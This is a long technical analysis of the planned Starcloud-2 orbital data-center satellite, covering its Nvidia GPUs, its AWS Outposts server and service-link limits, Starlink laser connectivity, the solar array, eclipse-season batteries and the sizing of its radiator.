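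The 72-GPU computer is still far too big for Starcloud-2. It weighs roughly half a metric ton, more than the whole satellite. Seventy-two of the most powerful Blackwell chips, at 1,400 watts each, would need about 100 kilowatts, more than twelve times what Starcloud-2 can generate, and Rubin GPUs draw even more. Starcloud-3, at three tons and 200 kilowatts, is closer to the right size.

*Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to launch the first Kyber Galaxy in 2027. It would go into Starmind, SpaceX's planned series of AI satellites. If SpaceX keeps to that date, Nvidia's first data-center hardware built for space will fly with Starcloud's largest competitor, about a year before Starcloud hoped to fly its module. The date depends on Starship, so it may well slip.

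The announcement also leaves the future of the Space-1 module unclear. Nvidia's *Space Computing* page still listed the module in August, but by December it listed Kyber Galaxy instead, with one version that performs like a 72-GPU system and another that performs like a 4-GPU system. The smaller version may be the Space-1 module under a new name, since four GPUs would suit a satellite that cannot power a whole rack. Nvidia has not said so, and it may have dropped the original design.

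*The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that other companies' spacecraft may also carry Kyber Galaxy, and Nvidia leaves the satellite, solar panels, cooling and launch to its partners. Starcloud could still buy the computer and build the rest, which Johnston says it is good at, but it would then be one of several customers.

### What a Blackwell flight would still teach

Flying a standard Blackwell chip could be useful even if Starcloud's later satellites use hardware built for space, because much of what the flight would test has little to do with the chip's generation. Starcloud has never pumped liquid past a GPU in orbit or kept one at full load for months. A B200 gives off up to 1,000 watts of heat from a package that fits in one hand. Rubin GPUs will give off even more, so if Starcloud's custom heat sinks cannot cool a B200, they will not be able to cool its successor.

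The B200 also resembles a Rubin GPU more than the H100 does. The H100 has one large piece of silicon surrounded by stacks of memory, while the B200 and the Rubin GPU each have two large pieces joined side by side in one package, with more memory around them. Larger packages strain more when heated, cooled or shaken, so a B200 that survives launch and a year of work would be useful evidence about how to mount the next generation.

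Radiation results from the B200 would carry over less well to Rubin, which has smaller transistors made with a newer process and to which Nvidia is adding protection that the B200 lacks. One or two B200s are too few to measure a failure rate. Even if both work for two years, the true rate could still be several times what a data center on the ground would accept. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a failure rate even 10 percent higher than on Earth would wipe out the savings on energy. Measuring a difference that small would take thousands of chips.

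The schedule also limits which later designs can use Starcloud-2's results. The satellite will not fly before 2027, so a year of results would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. That is too late to change the first Kyber Galaxy and probably too late for a module due in orbit the same year, but in time for Starcloud-3, which needs Starship and which Johnston expects around 2029 or 2030.

The flight matters most for Starcloud's plan to host customers' own chips. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud would eventually like to offer "a box" with power, cooling and a connection, where customers install whatever chips they choose. Most of those chips will be standard ones designed for the ground, so the plan does not depend on Nvidia's space hardware. Customers will have some reason to trust the box with their own hardware if a standard B200 runs for years on Starcloud-2. If it fails while Kyber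 Galaxy works, they will have a good reason to buy from Nvidia and SpaceX instead.

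## The AWS server and the laser link to the ground

Cloud customers expect to be able to start a program at any hour without asking anyone, so Starcloud-2 needs software that lets outsiders rent its computers and a nearly constant connection to the ground. Starcloud plans to fly a server from AWS, which already has such software, and to connect through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The server depends heavily on the connection because AWS manages its equipment from the ground over a permanent network link.

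### Which server

On February 9, 2026, Johnston wrote on LinkedIn that Starcloud would be the first to launch AWS Outposts hardware to space. Clint Crosier, the head of AWS's aerospace and satellite business, replied that his team was "very proud to be supporting" the flight, CRN reported. Crosier confirmed in his reply that AWS is involved, but did not say what it is contributing or who is paying whom.

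Seven weeks later, Payload listed "AWS Outposts hardware" among the satellite's equipment, while The Next Web listed "an AWS server blade". These are almost certainly the same item, since neither outlet listed two AWS machines. A blade is a thin server that slides into a shared enclosure, but journalists use the word loosely for any flat server.

Neither company has named a model, but the satellite's size limits the options. AWS has sold Outposts as full racks and as single servers. A rack has 42 slots ("42U"), each 1.75 inches high, so it stands nearly 1.9 meters tall. Even the compact version that AWS (2026) released in September fills a whole rack. The single servers are flat boxes one or two slots high. The table combines weights and sizes from AWS's *User Guide for Outposts servers* (2025) with computing specifications from Spectro Cloud's *AWS Outposts Server + Palette* (2026), a software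 vendor's blog post.

| | 1U server | 2U server |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Graviton2, AWS's own design | Intel Xeon, third generation |
| Virtual processors | 64 | 128 |
| Memory | 128 GiB | 256 GiB |
| Storage | 4 TB | 8 TB |
| Weight | 12 kg | 16 kg |
| Height, width, depth | 4 × 45 × 61 cm | 9 × 45 × 76 cm |

Either would account for less than 4 percent of the satellite's planned mass. AWS rates the power supply at up to 1,600 watts, a fifth of what Starcloud-2 would generate, although a server normally draws much less than its rating.

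Neither server has a GPU, so the AWS machine would have to pass AI work to the Nvidia chips over the satellite's internal network. It would do the supporting work, such as receiving files, preparing data and storing results. Starcloud has not explained how it will connect the server to the chips.

AWS has stopped selling both servers. The notice is undated, but it was not in the 2025 guide, so AWS probably made the decision later. AWS is moving existing customers to racks and working on smaller Outposts equipment. Starcloud may fly one of the discontinued servers, perhaps heavily modified, or an early version of whatever replaces them. The hardware of an old model would be fine, but AWS would have to keep supporting its software for as long as the satellite works, which Starcloud hopes will be about five years.

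The AWS plan has received less attention since the spring. SpaceNews still counted AWS as a partner in May, but The Next Web did not mention an AWS server in its August report on the two satellites due in 2027. The omission is only weak evidence that the plan has changed, since the report was mostly about money and rockets.

### What "first" means here

Johnston's claim covers only Outposts equipment. Other AWS hardware reached space in April 2022, when the private crew of Axiom Space's Ax-1 mission took a Snowcone to the International Space Station. The Snowcone was a portable storage and computing device weighing about two kilograms. AWS staff operated it from the ground and used it to recognize objects in photographs taken on the station.

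AWS software has also flown on a satellite. In 2022 AWS worked with D-Orbit, an Italian company that operates small spacecraft, and Unibap, a Swedish maker of space computers, to run AWS programs for ten months on a Unibap computer aboard a D-Orbit satellite. The programs sorted images and shrank them by up to 42 percent before the satellite sent them to the ground.

So Starcloud can claim the first Outposts hardware in space if nobody else flies any first, but not the first AWS computer or software. The Outposts flight would still be harder than either earlier project. The Snowcone sat in an air-filled cabin with astronauts nearby, and AWS built it for places with poor connections or none, whereas an Outposts server has to stay connected to AWS.

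### How AWS manages the server

AWS groups its data centers into geographic regions. An Outposts server works as a small, distant part of one region. The customer's programs run on the server, while most of the software that controls the server runs in the region.

The server and its AWS region communicate over the "service link", a set of encrypted connections. According to AWS's *Anchor connectivity*, the server opens these connections itself, to fixed points in the region. This suits a satellite because AWS doesn't have to locate it to connect. AWS uses the link to monitor the server, update its software and pass on customers' commands.

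The server needs the link to start a program. The customer asks the region for an "instance", a virtual computer that occupies part of the server. The region checks the request and sends the order over the service link. The server then downloads a machine image, a file containing the operating system and other software, and starts the instance from it. It keeps no copy of the image, so it must download the file again each time it starts an instance.

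AWS's *Connectivity through service link* requires the customer to provide a connection to the region of at least 500 megabits per second, with a backup. A message must reach the region and return within 175 milliseconds. Each server can use at most 500 megabits per second of the link. At that speed, an 8 GB machine image would take a little over two minutes to arrive, and one that also contained the 140 GB language model from the Blackwell example would take about 39 minutes.

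Starcloud could avoid most of that wait by keeping large models in separate storage on the satellite. It would need to do so anyway, because the server's internal drives lose an instance's data when the instance ends. AWS supports using other manufacturers' storage with these servers to hold data and start instances.

### When the connection drops

The server keeps running when the service link breaks. The table shows what happens during a break and is based mainly on AWS's guide. The entry on network routes comes from AWS's *Application/workload routing*, and the entry on logins comes from Spectro Cloud.

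| Function | While the link is down |
|---|---|
| Programs already running | They continue |
| Data on the server's drives | Running programs can still use it |
| Traffic with other equipment on the local network | It continues |
| Starting, stopping or deleting instances | Commands may fail |
| Requests from users on the internet | They cannot arrive by the standard route |
| Internet name lookups through AWS | They stop |
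| Changes to network routes | They have to wait |
| New logins that the region must approve | They may fail |
| Performance records and logs | The server keeps them for up to seven days, after which some may be lost |

People who use an Outposts server on the ground are often in the same building, so a factory that loses its internet connection can keep using the server over its own network. In orbit, the local network connects the server only to the satellite's other computers and payloads. If the link to the ground broke, a program already analyzing radar images could continue, but people on Earth would lose access to the server.

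Short breaks in the connection should do little harm, but long ones would defeat the purpose of flying an Outposts server, and they would be routine if the satellite had only a radio. A satellite in low orbit stays in range of a ground station for about ten minutes at a time. Even a station near one of the poles, which would be in range on almost all of the satellite's roughly 15 daily orbits, would provide only about two and a half hours of contact a day. The server would be disconnected for the other 90 percent of the time, and AWS would send an automatic alert each time the connection was lost. Neither AWS nor the customer can switch these alerts off.

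The need for a link also conflicts with one of Starcloud's older promises. On its Starcloud-2 web page, the company offers customers on Earth a cloud "fully independent of Earth" for secure storage and backup. A standard Outposts server cannot provide that, because it is managed from an AWS region on the ground. If either the region or the laser link failed, AWS could no longer manage the server.

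Starcloud could reduce this dependence with extra software. Spectro Cloud sells a system that puts the controls for a group of programs on the Outposts server, so that new programs can start during a break in the connection. The company has a commercial interest in stressing the problem, but AWS's documents support its description. Starcloud could write something similar for the rest of the satellite, since the Nvidia chips do not need AWS to run.

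### A server built for a room

AWS's instructions are written for a server that people can reach. If a server breaks beyond repair, AWS ships a replacement, and the customer unplugs the old one, installs the new one and mails the old one back. Some of AWS's steps for fixing a server that fails to start must also be done by hand, such as realigning a network cable or plugging in one power cord, waiting 30 seconds and plugging in the other. Starcloud would have to build remote switches for as many of these jobs as possible. It could also carry a spare server, which would add only about 12 to 16 kilograms before any modifications for use in space.

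AWS warns that a server may not return to service by itself after a complete power outage, and advises against switching the power off and on repeatedly. But satellites commonly shut down everything except their essential systems when something goes wrong, and wait for instructions. Starcloud's engineers need to know that the AWS server will restart after such a shutdown, which they can test on the ground.

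Cooling requires the biggest change to the hardware. AWS specifies filtered air between 5 and 35 degrees Celsius, 15 centimeters of clearance in front and behind, and a room no higher than 3,050 meters above sea level, because thin air carries away less heat. The server shuts itself down outside the temperature range, and its fans can't cool it in a vacuum. Starcloud could replace the fans and heat sinks with the liquid cooling it plans for its GPUs, but that means rebuilding a machine that normally belongs to AWS. It could instead seal the server in a box of air and cool the box, which adds weight. The standard server also runs on alternating current, so Starcloud has to supply that or bypass the power supply, as it did with the H100.

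AWS also assumes that an Outposts server stays in one place. A customer registers a street address for each server and chooses a region, usually a nearby one. Starcloud-2 would circle the Earth every hour and a half, so its distance from the region would change constantly. AWS may be able to enter Starcloud's office as the address, but the changing distance would still affect how long messages take, and they have to stay within the 175-millisecond limit. A relay satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, would add far too much delay. Starlink's satellites are low enough that a connection through them might meet the limit.

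### Starlink's Mini Lasers

Starcloud announced on May 26, 2026, that it had ordered more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers from SpaceX, enough for at least 25 satellites with two each. Starcloud says each optical terminal can carry up to 25 gigabits per second over distances of up to 4,000 kilometers, and more over shorter distances. Neither company disclosed the price.

Starcloud-2 would be the first Starcloud satellite to carry Mini Lasers, Johnston said in SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, although he expects most of the lasers ordered to go to Starcloud-3. They would connect Starcloud-2 to Starlink's network, in which satellites pass data to one another by laser until one of them can send it to the ground. That network had about 10,000 satellites by March. The lasers have a range of 4,000 kilometers, so Starcloud-2 should nearly always have several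 Starlink satellites within reach.

Staying connected is still difficult because Starcloud-2 would fly close to the poles, while most Starlink satellites follow orbits tilted about 53 degrees to the equator. Its laser would have to track satellites that often pass at several kilometers per second, and switch to a new one every few minutes. Two terminals make this easier, because one can hold the current link while the other finds the next satellite. If one fails, the other can still connect, but it would have to drop each link before making the next.

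The number of terminals seems to have changed. In December 2025, Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud-2 would have three. He may have reduced the number or may still plan to add one from another manufacturer. A different terminal could be useful for military customers because the US Space Development Agency's satellites use their own laser standard.

SpaceX has used lasers on its own satellites for years, so the basic technology is not in much doubt, but the company has much less experience with lasers on other companies' spacecraft. Vast, which is building a commercial space station, announced in 2024 that it would use Starlink lasers in 2025, but by May 2026 its launch had been delayed to 2027 at the earliest. Muon Space, a satellite manufacturer, expected to launch its first satellite with Starlink equipment in early 2027. Starcloud may therefore be among the first outside companies to rely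 on a Mini Laser in orbit.

The contract makes Starcloud dependent on SpaceX, its launch provider and competitor, for its connection as well. AWS would also be managing the server through a rival of its parent company, Amazon, which is building its own satellite internet network, Amazon Leo, to compete with SpaceX's Starlink.

### From a user to the satellite and back

The route below shows how a question from someone in Chicago might reach a program on the AWS server. Starcloud has not published its network design, so the route combines AWS's standard arrangement with the way Starlink works.

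1. The question travels over the ordinary internet to the AWS region that manages the server. AWS sends internet traffic through the region unless the customer has set up a local route.
2. The region puts the question into the service link's encrypted connection.
3. The data travels to a Starlink ground station, which sends it up by radio to a Starlink satellite.
4. Starlink satellites pass it along by laser until it reaches one near Starcloud-2, which sends it to a Mini Laser on board.
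5. The satellite's internal network delivers it to the AWS server. The customer's program reads the question and gives the AI work to an Nvidia chip.
6. The program sends the answer back along the same route.

The data therefore still crosses the last few hundred kilometers by radio, through ground stations that Starlink's other customers also use. Starcloud wrote that the lasers eliminate the need to send data "directly through bandwidth-constrained ground stations", which is true of its own data links. Starcloud gains access to a large existing network without building one, but its share of that network could carry data more slowly than the laser.

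Distance adds little to the time a user waits. If the path through space is 8,000 kilometers long, light takes 27 milliseconds each way, while a B200 running the 70-billion-parameter model would take about nine seconds to write a 500-token answer.

AWS's limit of 175 milliseconds is a tighter constraint. At its farthest, Starcloud-2 would be on the opposite side of the world from its AWS region. The shortest path at Starlink's altitude would then be about 21,700 kilometers, and light would take 145 milliseconds to make the round trip. That leaves 30 milliseconds for the descent to the ground, any detours between satellites and the electronics. The connection would probably exceed the limit on some orbits. The limit is a condition of AWS's service, not a physical one, so a slightly slower link should still work, but AWS would have to agree to support it.

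### Moving a terabyte

A terabyte (TB) is 8,000 gigabits. One Mini Laser at its full rate of 25 gigabits per second could send it in

8,000 ÷ 25 = 320 seconds, or 5 minutes 20 seconds.

A radio link of 800 megabits per second, for example, would need 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to send one terabyte. A satellite that sends data directly to the ground can do so only while it passes over a station. At ten minutes per pass, the transfer would take 17 passes, or more than a day even with a station near the pole.

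The next table adds the AWS server's two limits (its network port and the service link) and shows how long each connection would take to deliver the 140 GB model.

| Connection | Gigabits per second | Time for 1 TB | Time for a 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Mini Laser | 25 | 5 min 20 s | 45 s |
| AWS server's network port | 10 | 13 min 20 s | 1 min 52 s |
| Example radio link | 0.8 | 2.8 hours of contact | 23 min of contact |
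| AWS service link | 0.5 | 4.4 hours | 37 min |

The service link is slower than the example radio. A customer who moved everything through AWS's standard route would use 2 percent of one laser's capacity. The link is adequate for commands, questions and short answers, but Starcloud will need another route for large files. The AWS server's local network interface would let it exchange data with the rest of the satellite without going through the AWS region. The server's port limits that route to 10 gigabits per second, so it would make more sense to send raw radar or camera data straight to the satellite's own storage and GPUs.

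A single laser could not keep up with the busiest radar satellites in real time. At the five gigabytes (40 gigabits) per second that Johnston described to Sequoia Capital, one minute of radar recording would produce 300 GB and take 96 seconds to send. That delay is workable because radar satellites usually record for only part of each orbit, but the sending satellite also needs a fast laser terminal. Much of the time saving promised for wildfire detection and similar work depends on customers buying these terminals.

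A rate of 25 gigabits per second is generous for Starcloud-2, whose chips are far more likely to run short of electricity than of data. Johnston told SpaceNews that this rate would give the 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 more connectivity per watt than the average data center on the ground. Starcloud-2 would have the same lasers and a twenty-fifth of the power, so its connectivity per watt would be 25 times as high as Starcloud-3's.

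Training a large model in orbit, by contrast, can require petabytes of data (thousands of terabytes), and one petabyte would take 3.7 days to send over a single laser at full speed. According to SiliconANGLE, Starcloud proposed in an early paper to launch such datasets in small modules that would dock with the data center. Starcloud-2 does not need these modules because it is mainly for inference.

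### How to tell whether the cloud works

A photograph of the AWS server and a first message from orbit would show that the hardware survived the launch. Continuous remote management would be much better evidence that the server is usable. AWS records whether each Outposts server is connected to its region, so Starcloud could publish the share of a month that the link was up. At 99 percent, the server would be out of reach for about seven hours. Many customers could accept that for analyzing images, but not for a service that people use all day. It would also help to know how long the longest break lasted.

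AWS should also be able to update the server in orbit and bring it back after a restart. Updates are a normal part of running an Outposts server, and one that AWS was reluctant to restart would fall behind on security fixes.

The other good test is whether an outside customer can use its own account to choose the satellite, load its software, run it, get a result and shut the program down without help from a Starcloud engineer. The AWS server may make this difficult. AWS designed Outposts for one organization at a time, and an owner can normally share a server only with accounts in the same AWS organization. To rent the server to the public, Starcloud would need a special arrangement with AWS or its own software on top.

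The first customer to pass this test may not use the AWS server. Crusoe, an AI data center company, plans to run its cloud software, Crusoe Cloud, on a Starcloud satellite. AI Magazine (2026) reported in February that the companies called it the first public cloud in space and expected to offer GPU capacity by early 2027. SpaceNews later named Crusoe as an early customer for Starcloud-2. Starcloud will have a working cloud even if the AWS server fails, provided Crusoe's customers can rent a GPU on the satellite through Crusoe's ordinary website. If they have to send their programs to Starcloud's engineers and wait for a slot, Starcloud, which has 25 employees, will be able to serve only a few of them.

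## Supplying eight kilowatts and getting rid of the heat

Customers can rent a GPU at any hour only if the satellite can always power and cool it. Almost all the power becomes heat, so the satellite has to remove nearly as much energy as it supplies. Of Starcloud-2's 8,000 watts, perhaps a few dozen would leave as radio waves and laser light, and the satellite has to radiate the rest as infrared. It therefore needs one large surface to collect energy and another to radiate heat. Satellites have flown with bigger solar arrays for decades, but the radiator is new, and Johnston told SpaceNews that flying it "will be a huge milestone".

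### The solar array

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. Good solar cells for space turn about 28 percent of that into electricity, and it is reasonable to take off another 10 percent for the gaps between cells and for losses in the wiring and voltage conversion. Each square meter of panel then supplies

1,361 × 0.28 × 0.9 = 343 watts,

and 8 kilowatts takes about 23 square meters, for example two wings of 2 by 6 meters.

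The real array could well be larger. In their white paper, *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), Starcloud's founders preferred cheap silicon cells and assumed an efficiency of 22 percent, which would make the array 30 square meters. A more cautious estimate uses a one-megawatt design cited in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. That design, which includes spare area to allow for aging panels, works out at 4.5 square meters per kilowatt of total load, or 36 square meters for Starcloud-2.

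Radiation slowly damages solar cells, so the array will produce less power as it ages. Feilden and colleagues cite a loss of 0.15 percent a year for well-chosen cells, at which rate Starcloud-2 would lose about 60 watts in five years. At 2.5 percent a year, a more ordinary rate in low orbit, it would lose nearly a kilowatt over the same period, as much as one B200 draws. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud will fit more panel area than it needs at first. He has not said whether the 8 kilowatts is the array's output when new or at the end of its life.

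Turyshev adds a quarter to the computing load to cover voltage conversion, coolant pumps, steering, communications and other housekeeping. At that ratio, 6.4 of the 8 kilowatts would be left for the Nvidia chips, the AWS server, the bitcoin miner and the customers' equipment. Three B200s with their supporting electronics would use between 3.8 and 5.4 kilowatts of that, so the satellite would have enough power, but not much to spare.

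Eight kilowatts is a lot for a satellite of this weight. In 2024, SpaceNews reported that the manufacturer LeoStella had designed a 500-kilogram-class satellite with a solar array upgraded to deliver one kilowatt. But at least one commercial satellite was designed to generate more than eight. K2 Space, which builds large satellites, designed its Gravitas spacecraft with arrays that generate 20 kilowatts, according to *Investors commit quarter-billion dollars to startup designing “Giga” satellites*. Gravitas launched in March 2026, and Kleiner Perkins, one of K2's investors, says it is working.

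The weight also looks achievable. At 450 kilograms, Starcloud-2 would have about 70 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches its computers, compared with Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 for a much larger orbital data center. Small satellites usually weigh more per kilowatt than large ones, because each needs its own radio, computer and steering system however little power it has.

### The eclipse season

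Johnston told McKinsey that a dawn-dusk orbit "eliminates the need for large-scale energy storage". A satellite that passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit would need much more equipment to do the same work.

Suppose Starcloud-2 spent 35 minutes of each orbit in the dark. To keep everything running, its batteries would have to supply

8 kilowatts × 35/60 hours = 4.7 kilowatt-hours.

Turyshev assumes that an aged battery system stores 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram, so the batteries would weigh 31 to 62 kilograms, up to a seventh of the satellite's mass. The array would have to grow from 23 to about 38 square meters, because it would have to run the computers and recharge the batteries at the same time during the remaining hour of sunlight. The batteries would also go through more than 5,000 cycles a year, which wears them out.

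The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this, but because the Earth's axis is tilted, it still passes through the shadow for part of the year. Starcloud (2026) applied to the FCC to fly its large constellation between 600 and 850 kilometers up, crossing the equator at about 6 o'clock local time. At 600 kilometers, eclipses would occur during about three months of the year and last up to 21 minutes per orbit. At 850 kilometers, the eclipse season would be closer to ten weeks and the longest eclipse about 16 minutes. In the lower orbit, the satellite would spend roughly 4 percent of the year in the dark, which agrees with the white paper's claim of power more than 95 percent of the time.

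The four percent loss of energy is small, but it is spread over about 1,400 interruptions. Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, a technical attachment to the same application, describes small batteries that run only the satellite's essential systems in eclipse. The batteries are not connected to the main computers, which draw power directly from the arrays through voltage regulators. On a satellite built this way, every customer's program would stop about 15 times a day during the eclipse season, and the AWS server would restart repeatedly, which AWS advises against.

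The filing covers the 88,000-satellite system, and Starcloud-2 may well carry larger batteries. It would need 18 to 37 kilograms of batteries to run at full power through a 21-minute eclipse, or less if it slowed its chips. On its page for the satellite, Starcloud promises customers "24/7 access", so it has a good reason to carry enough batteries.

On that page, Starcloud also describes the orbit only as "sun-synchronous", without specifying dawn-dusk. Many sun-synchronous orbits cross the day side near mid-morning or noon and pass through Earth's shadow on every revolution. A shared rocket takes its satellites to roughly the same orbit, so the launch Starcloud books will determine whether the satellite needs the small battery or the large one.

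### How large the radiator has to be

Any warm surface gives off infrared light, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

- P is the heat radiated, in watts.
- ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect radiator. It runs from 0 to 1, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
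- A is the radiating area in square meters. A flat panel with both sides open to space counts twice.
- T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

At 300 kelvins (27°C), a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 827 watts per square meter from its two sides together, so radiating 8 kilowatts takes 9.7 square meters of panel. At 330 kelvins (57°C), a 10 percent rise in absolute temperature, it takes only 6.6 square meters, almost a third less.

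These areas are too small for a real satellite, because the panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. In their white paper, Feilden and colleagues calculated that a panel at 20°C with one side in full sunlight would radiate 770 watts per square meter and absorb 137, for a net loss of 633.

The example understates the heat the panel absorbs from the Earth. A reader pointed out two errors in a comment on *Will we really put data centers in space*, an essay posted to an online forum. The calculation has the coating reflecting most of the Earth's infrared, as it does sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. It also counts the Earth's warmth on only one side of the panel while counting the panel's emission from both. Both points are correct, and the corrected figure is 522 watts. At that temperature, the correction enlarges the radiator needed for 8 kilowatts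 from 12.6 to 15.3 square meters.

The table applies the corrected method to Starcloud-2, using an emissivity of 0.9 and the white paper's figure of 9 percent for the share of sunlight the coating absorbs. The areas are for the panel itself, which radiates from both sides.

| Panel temperature | No outside heat | Edge toward the Sun | One side in full sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27°C (300 K) | 9.7 m² | 11.4 m² | 13.8 m² |
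| 45°C (318 K) | 7.7 m² | 8.7 m² | 10.0 m² |
| 57°C (330 K) | 6.6 m² | 7.4 m² | 8.3 m² |

Other estimates are similar. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a design that rejects 4 kilowatts at 45°C with about 4 square meters of two-sided panel, which scales to about 8 square meters for Starcloud-2's load. The megawatt design in Turyshev's study, scaled down to 8 kilowatts, needs 16 square meters of radiating surface, which a two-sided panel of 8 square meters would provide. All of these estimates rest on the same law, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the engineering. Still, Starcloud-2 almost certainly needs a radiator about the size of a parking space, and less than half the size of its solar array.

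The 23-square-meter solar array intercepts nearly 32 kilowatts of sunlight and turns a quarter of it into electricity. The panels reflect some of the remainder and radiate the rest from their front and back, so the array does not add to the radiator's load.

### From the chip to the panel

Starcloud-2 would cool its chips with a pumped loop of liquid. In such a loop, the heat takes the following path:

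1. It leaves the silicon through the chip's lid and a thin layer of heat-conducting paste.
2. It enters a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, which Starcloud's engineers would clamp onto the chip.
3. Coolant flowing through the channels picks up the heat, and a pump pushes the coolant out to the radiator.
4. Tubes in the radiator pass the heat to the panel. Heat pipes or sheets of graphite can spread it across the surface. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the warm end and condenses at the cool end, so it needs no pump.
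5. The panel radiates the heat, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

Heat flows only from warm to cool, so the temperature has to fall at every step from chip to radiator. If a chip works at 85°C, and the temperature drops 25 degrees across the paste, cold plate and coolant and another 5 to 10 across the panel, the panel's surface will average 50 to 55°C. That puts Starcloud-2 between the two lower rows of the table. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvins (97°C), and uses that temperature for the radiator. Musk's claim needs a correction, because a radiator at 97°C would need chips well above 100°C.

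Water that warms by 10 degrees would need to flow at only about 11.5 liters a minute, roughly the rate of a kitchen tap, to carry away 8 kilowatts of heat. For much larger stations, the white paper proposes a coolant that boils as it absorbs heat. This would reduce the required flow because boiling a liquid takes far more energy than warming it.

Starcloud has not named the coolant for Starcloud-2. In its debris report for the large constellation, Starcloud describes a liquid that several pumps circulate at less than two atmospheres. That rules out the liquid ammonia that cools the International Space Station, because ammonia boils at about −19°C at that pressure. Starcloud also told the FCC that any escaped liquid would persist as droplets, which suggests something less volatile than plain water, perhaps an oil, or water mixed with antifreeze.

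Plain water would be a risky coolant. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a water loop that relies on continuous sunlight to keep from freezing, but Starcloud-2 would lose that protection in the eclipse season. If its computers switched off as it entered Earth's shadow, a 60-kilogram radiator at 57°C would cool to about −30°C within 20 minutes. Starcloud could let the coolant bypass the radiator during eclipses, or choose a liquid that tolerates the cold.

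Some engineers would cool satellites without a pumped loop. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a satellite made of thousands of panels, each with its own solar cells and chips. Heat from each chip spreads into the panel behind it and radiates from there, so the cooling has no moving parts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* also finds it plausible to cool a 100-kilowatt satellite without pumps. This approach suits chips that are designed for it and spread thinly, but it suits Starcloud-2 less well because a B200 concentrates its heat in one small package and exchanges data with neighbors that have to sit close by. Radiator panels are passive and use less power than cooling equipment on the ground, as SiliconANGLE noted, but Starcloud-2 would also depend on the pumps that feed them.

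### A tenth of the space station's mass

In spring 2026, Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud had designed the radiator, built a mock-up and begun testing. He said the radiator had around a tenth of the mass per watt of the International Space Station's radiators and around a hundredth of the cost.

Starcloud needs most of that improvement just to build the satellite. The station's main cooling system rejects 70 kilowatts through six radiators of about 1.1 metric tons each, or roughly 10 watts per kilogram. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis by the research organization Forethought, gives about 13 watts per kilogram for radiators of that era. At either figure, a radiator for 8 kilowatts would weigh more than 600 kilograms, while the whole of Starcloud-2 is supposed to weigh 450. With a tenfold improvement, the radiator would weigh 60 to 80 kilograms.

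The tenfold claim is plausible, partly because the station's radiators shed little heat for their size. Each measures about 23 by 3.4 meters, so the six together shed only about 150 watts per square meter of panel. They run cold, with ammonia returning to the station at around 3°C, and NASA built them to last for decades on a station with people aboard. A Starcloud-2 panel would shed four to six and a half times as much heat per square meter, mainly because it could run hotter. To reach a tenth of the mass per watt, Starcloud would then have to cut the mass of each square meter by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5 compared with NASA's, which is a reasonable goal for a satellite with a planned life of about five years.

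Radiators designed on paper are much lighter for the heat they reject. Forethought considers 170 to 360 watts per kilogram achievable with carbon-fiber panels and special coatings, so an 8-kilowatt radiator would weigh 22 to 47 kilograms. The tethered design uses 5 kilograms to reject 2 kilowatts. Forethought adds that nobody has deployed a radiator with this performance at the scale an orbital data center would need, and hardware usually gets heavier between design and launch. It is unclear whether Johnston's figure includes the pumps, coolant and hinges.

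The cost claim is much harder to test because Starcloud has not published a price for either the station's radiators or its own. A hundredfold saving is conceivable, since NASA bought only a handful of units for a crewed station and also paid for their development. But the comparison would mostly reflect two different ways of buying hardware and reveal little about the quality of Starcloud's design.

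### The largest of its kind

Starcloud also claims that Starcloud-2 will carry the largest commercial deployable radiator ever sent to space. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published the radiator's area. The claim is also much narrower than one about all radiators in space. It leaves out the space station's radiators, which are many times larger but not commercial, and most of the cooling surface on big communications satellites, which shed heat through fixed panels on their bodies.

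SpaceX appears to already cool thousands of Starlink satellites with surfaces about as large as the radiator Starcloud-2 needs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a Starlink V2 mini would need 19 square meters of two-sided radiator to shed 40 kilowatts at 97°C, but adds that photographs suggest an area two to three times smaller, which would be 6 to 10 square meters. The estimate is rough because it ignores emissivity and absorbed heat, and the actual heat load is probably well below 40 kilowatts.

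K2's Gravitas is a weaker rival for the largest radiator than its 20-kilowatt arrays suggest. Its largest load is a 20-kilowatt electric thruster, and much of that energy leaves with the exhaust instead of warming the satellite, whereas a computer turns nearly all its power into heat. Starcloud may therefore be right that its radiator is the largest of its kind, but whether it can shed 8 kilowatts for years matters far more to a buyer of computing time.

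### Objections from thermal engineers

Starcloud-2's radiator panel would be smaller than its solar array, so skeptics' common objection that orbital data centers need impossibly large radiators does not hold for it. The objection is stronger for Starcloud-3, a 200-kilowatt satellite that would need about 207 square meters of radiator at 57°C with one side in sunlight. At ten times the station's performance, by Forethought's figure, that radiator would weigh about 1.5 metric tons, half of the three tons that Starcloud plans for the entire spacecraft. The radiator that Johnston described is therefore good enough for Starcloud-2, but Starcloud-3 would need one closer to the best designs on paper.

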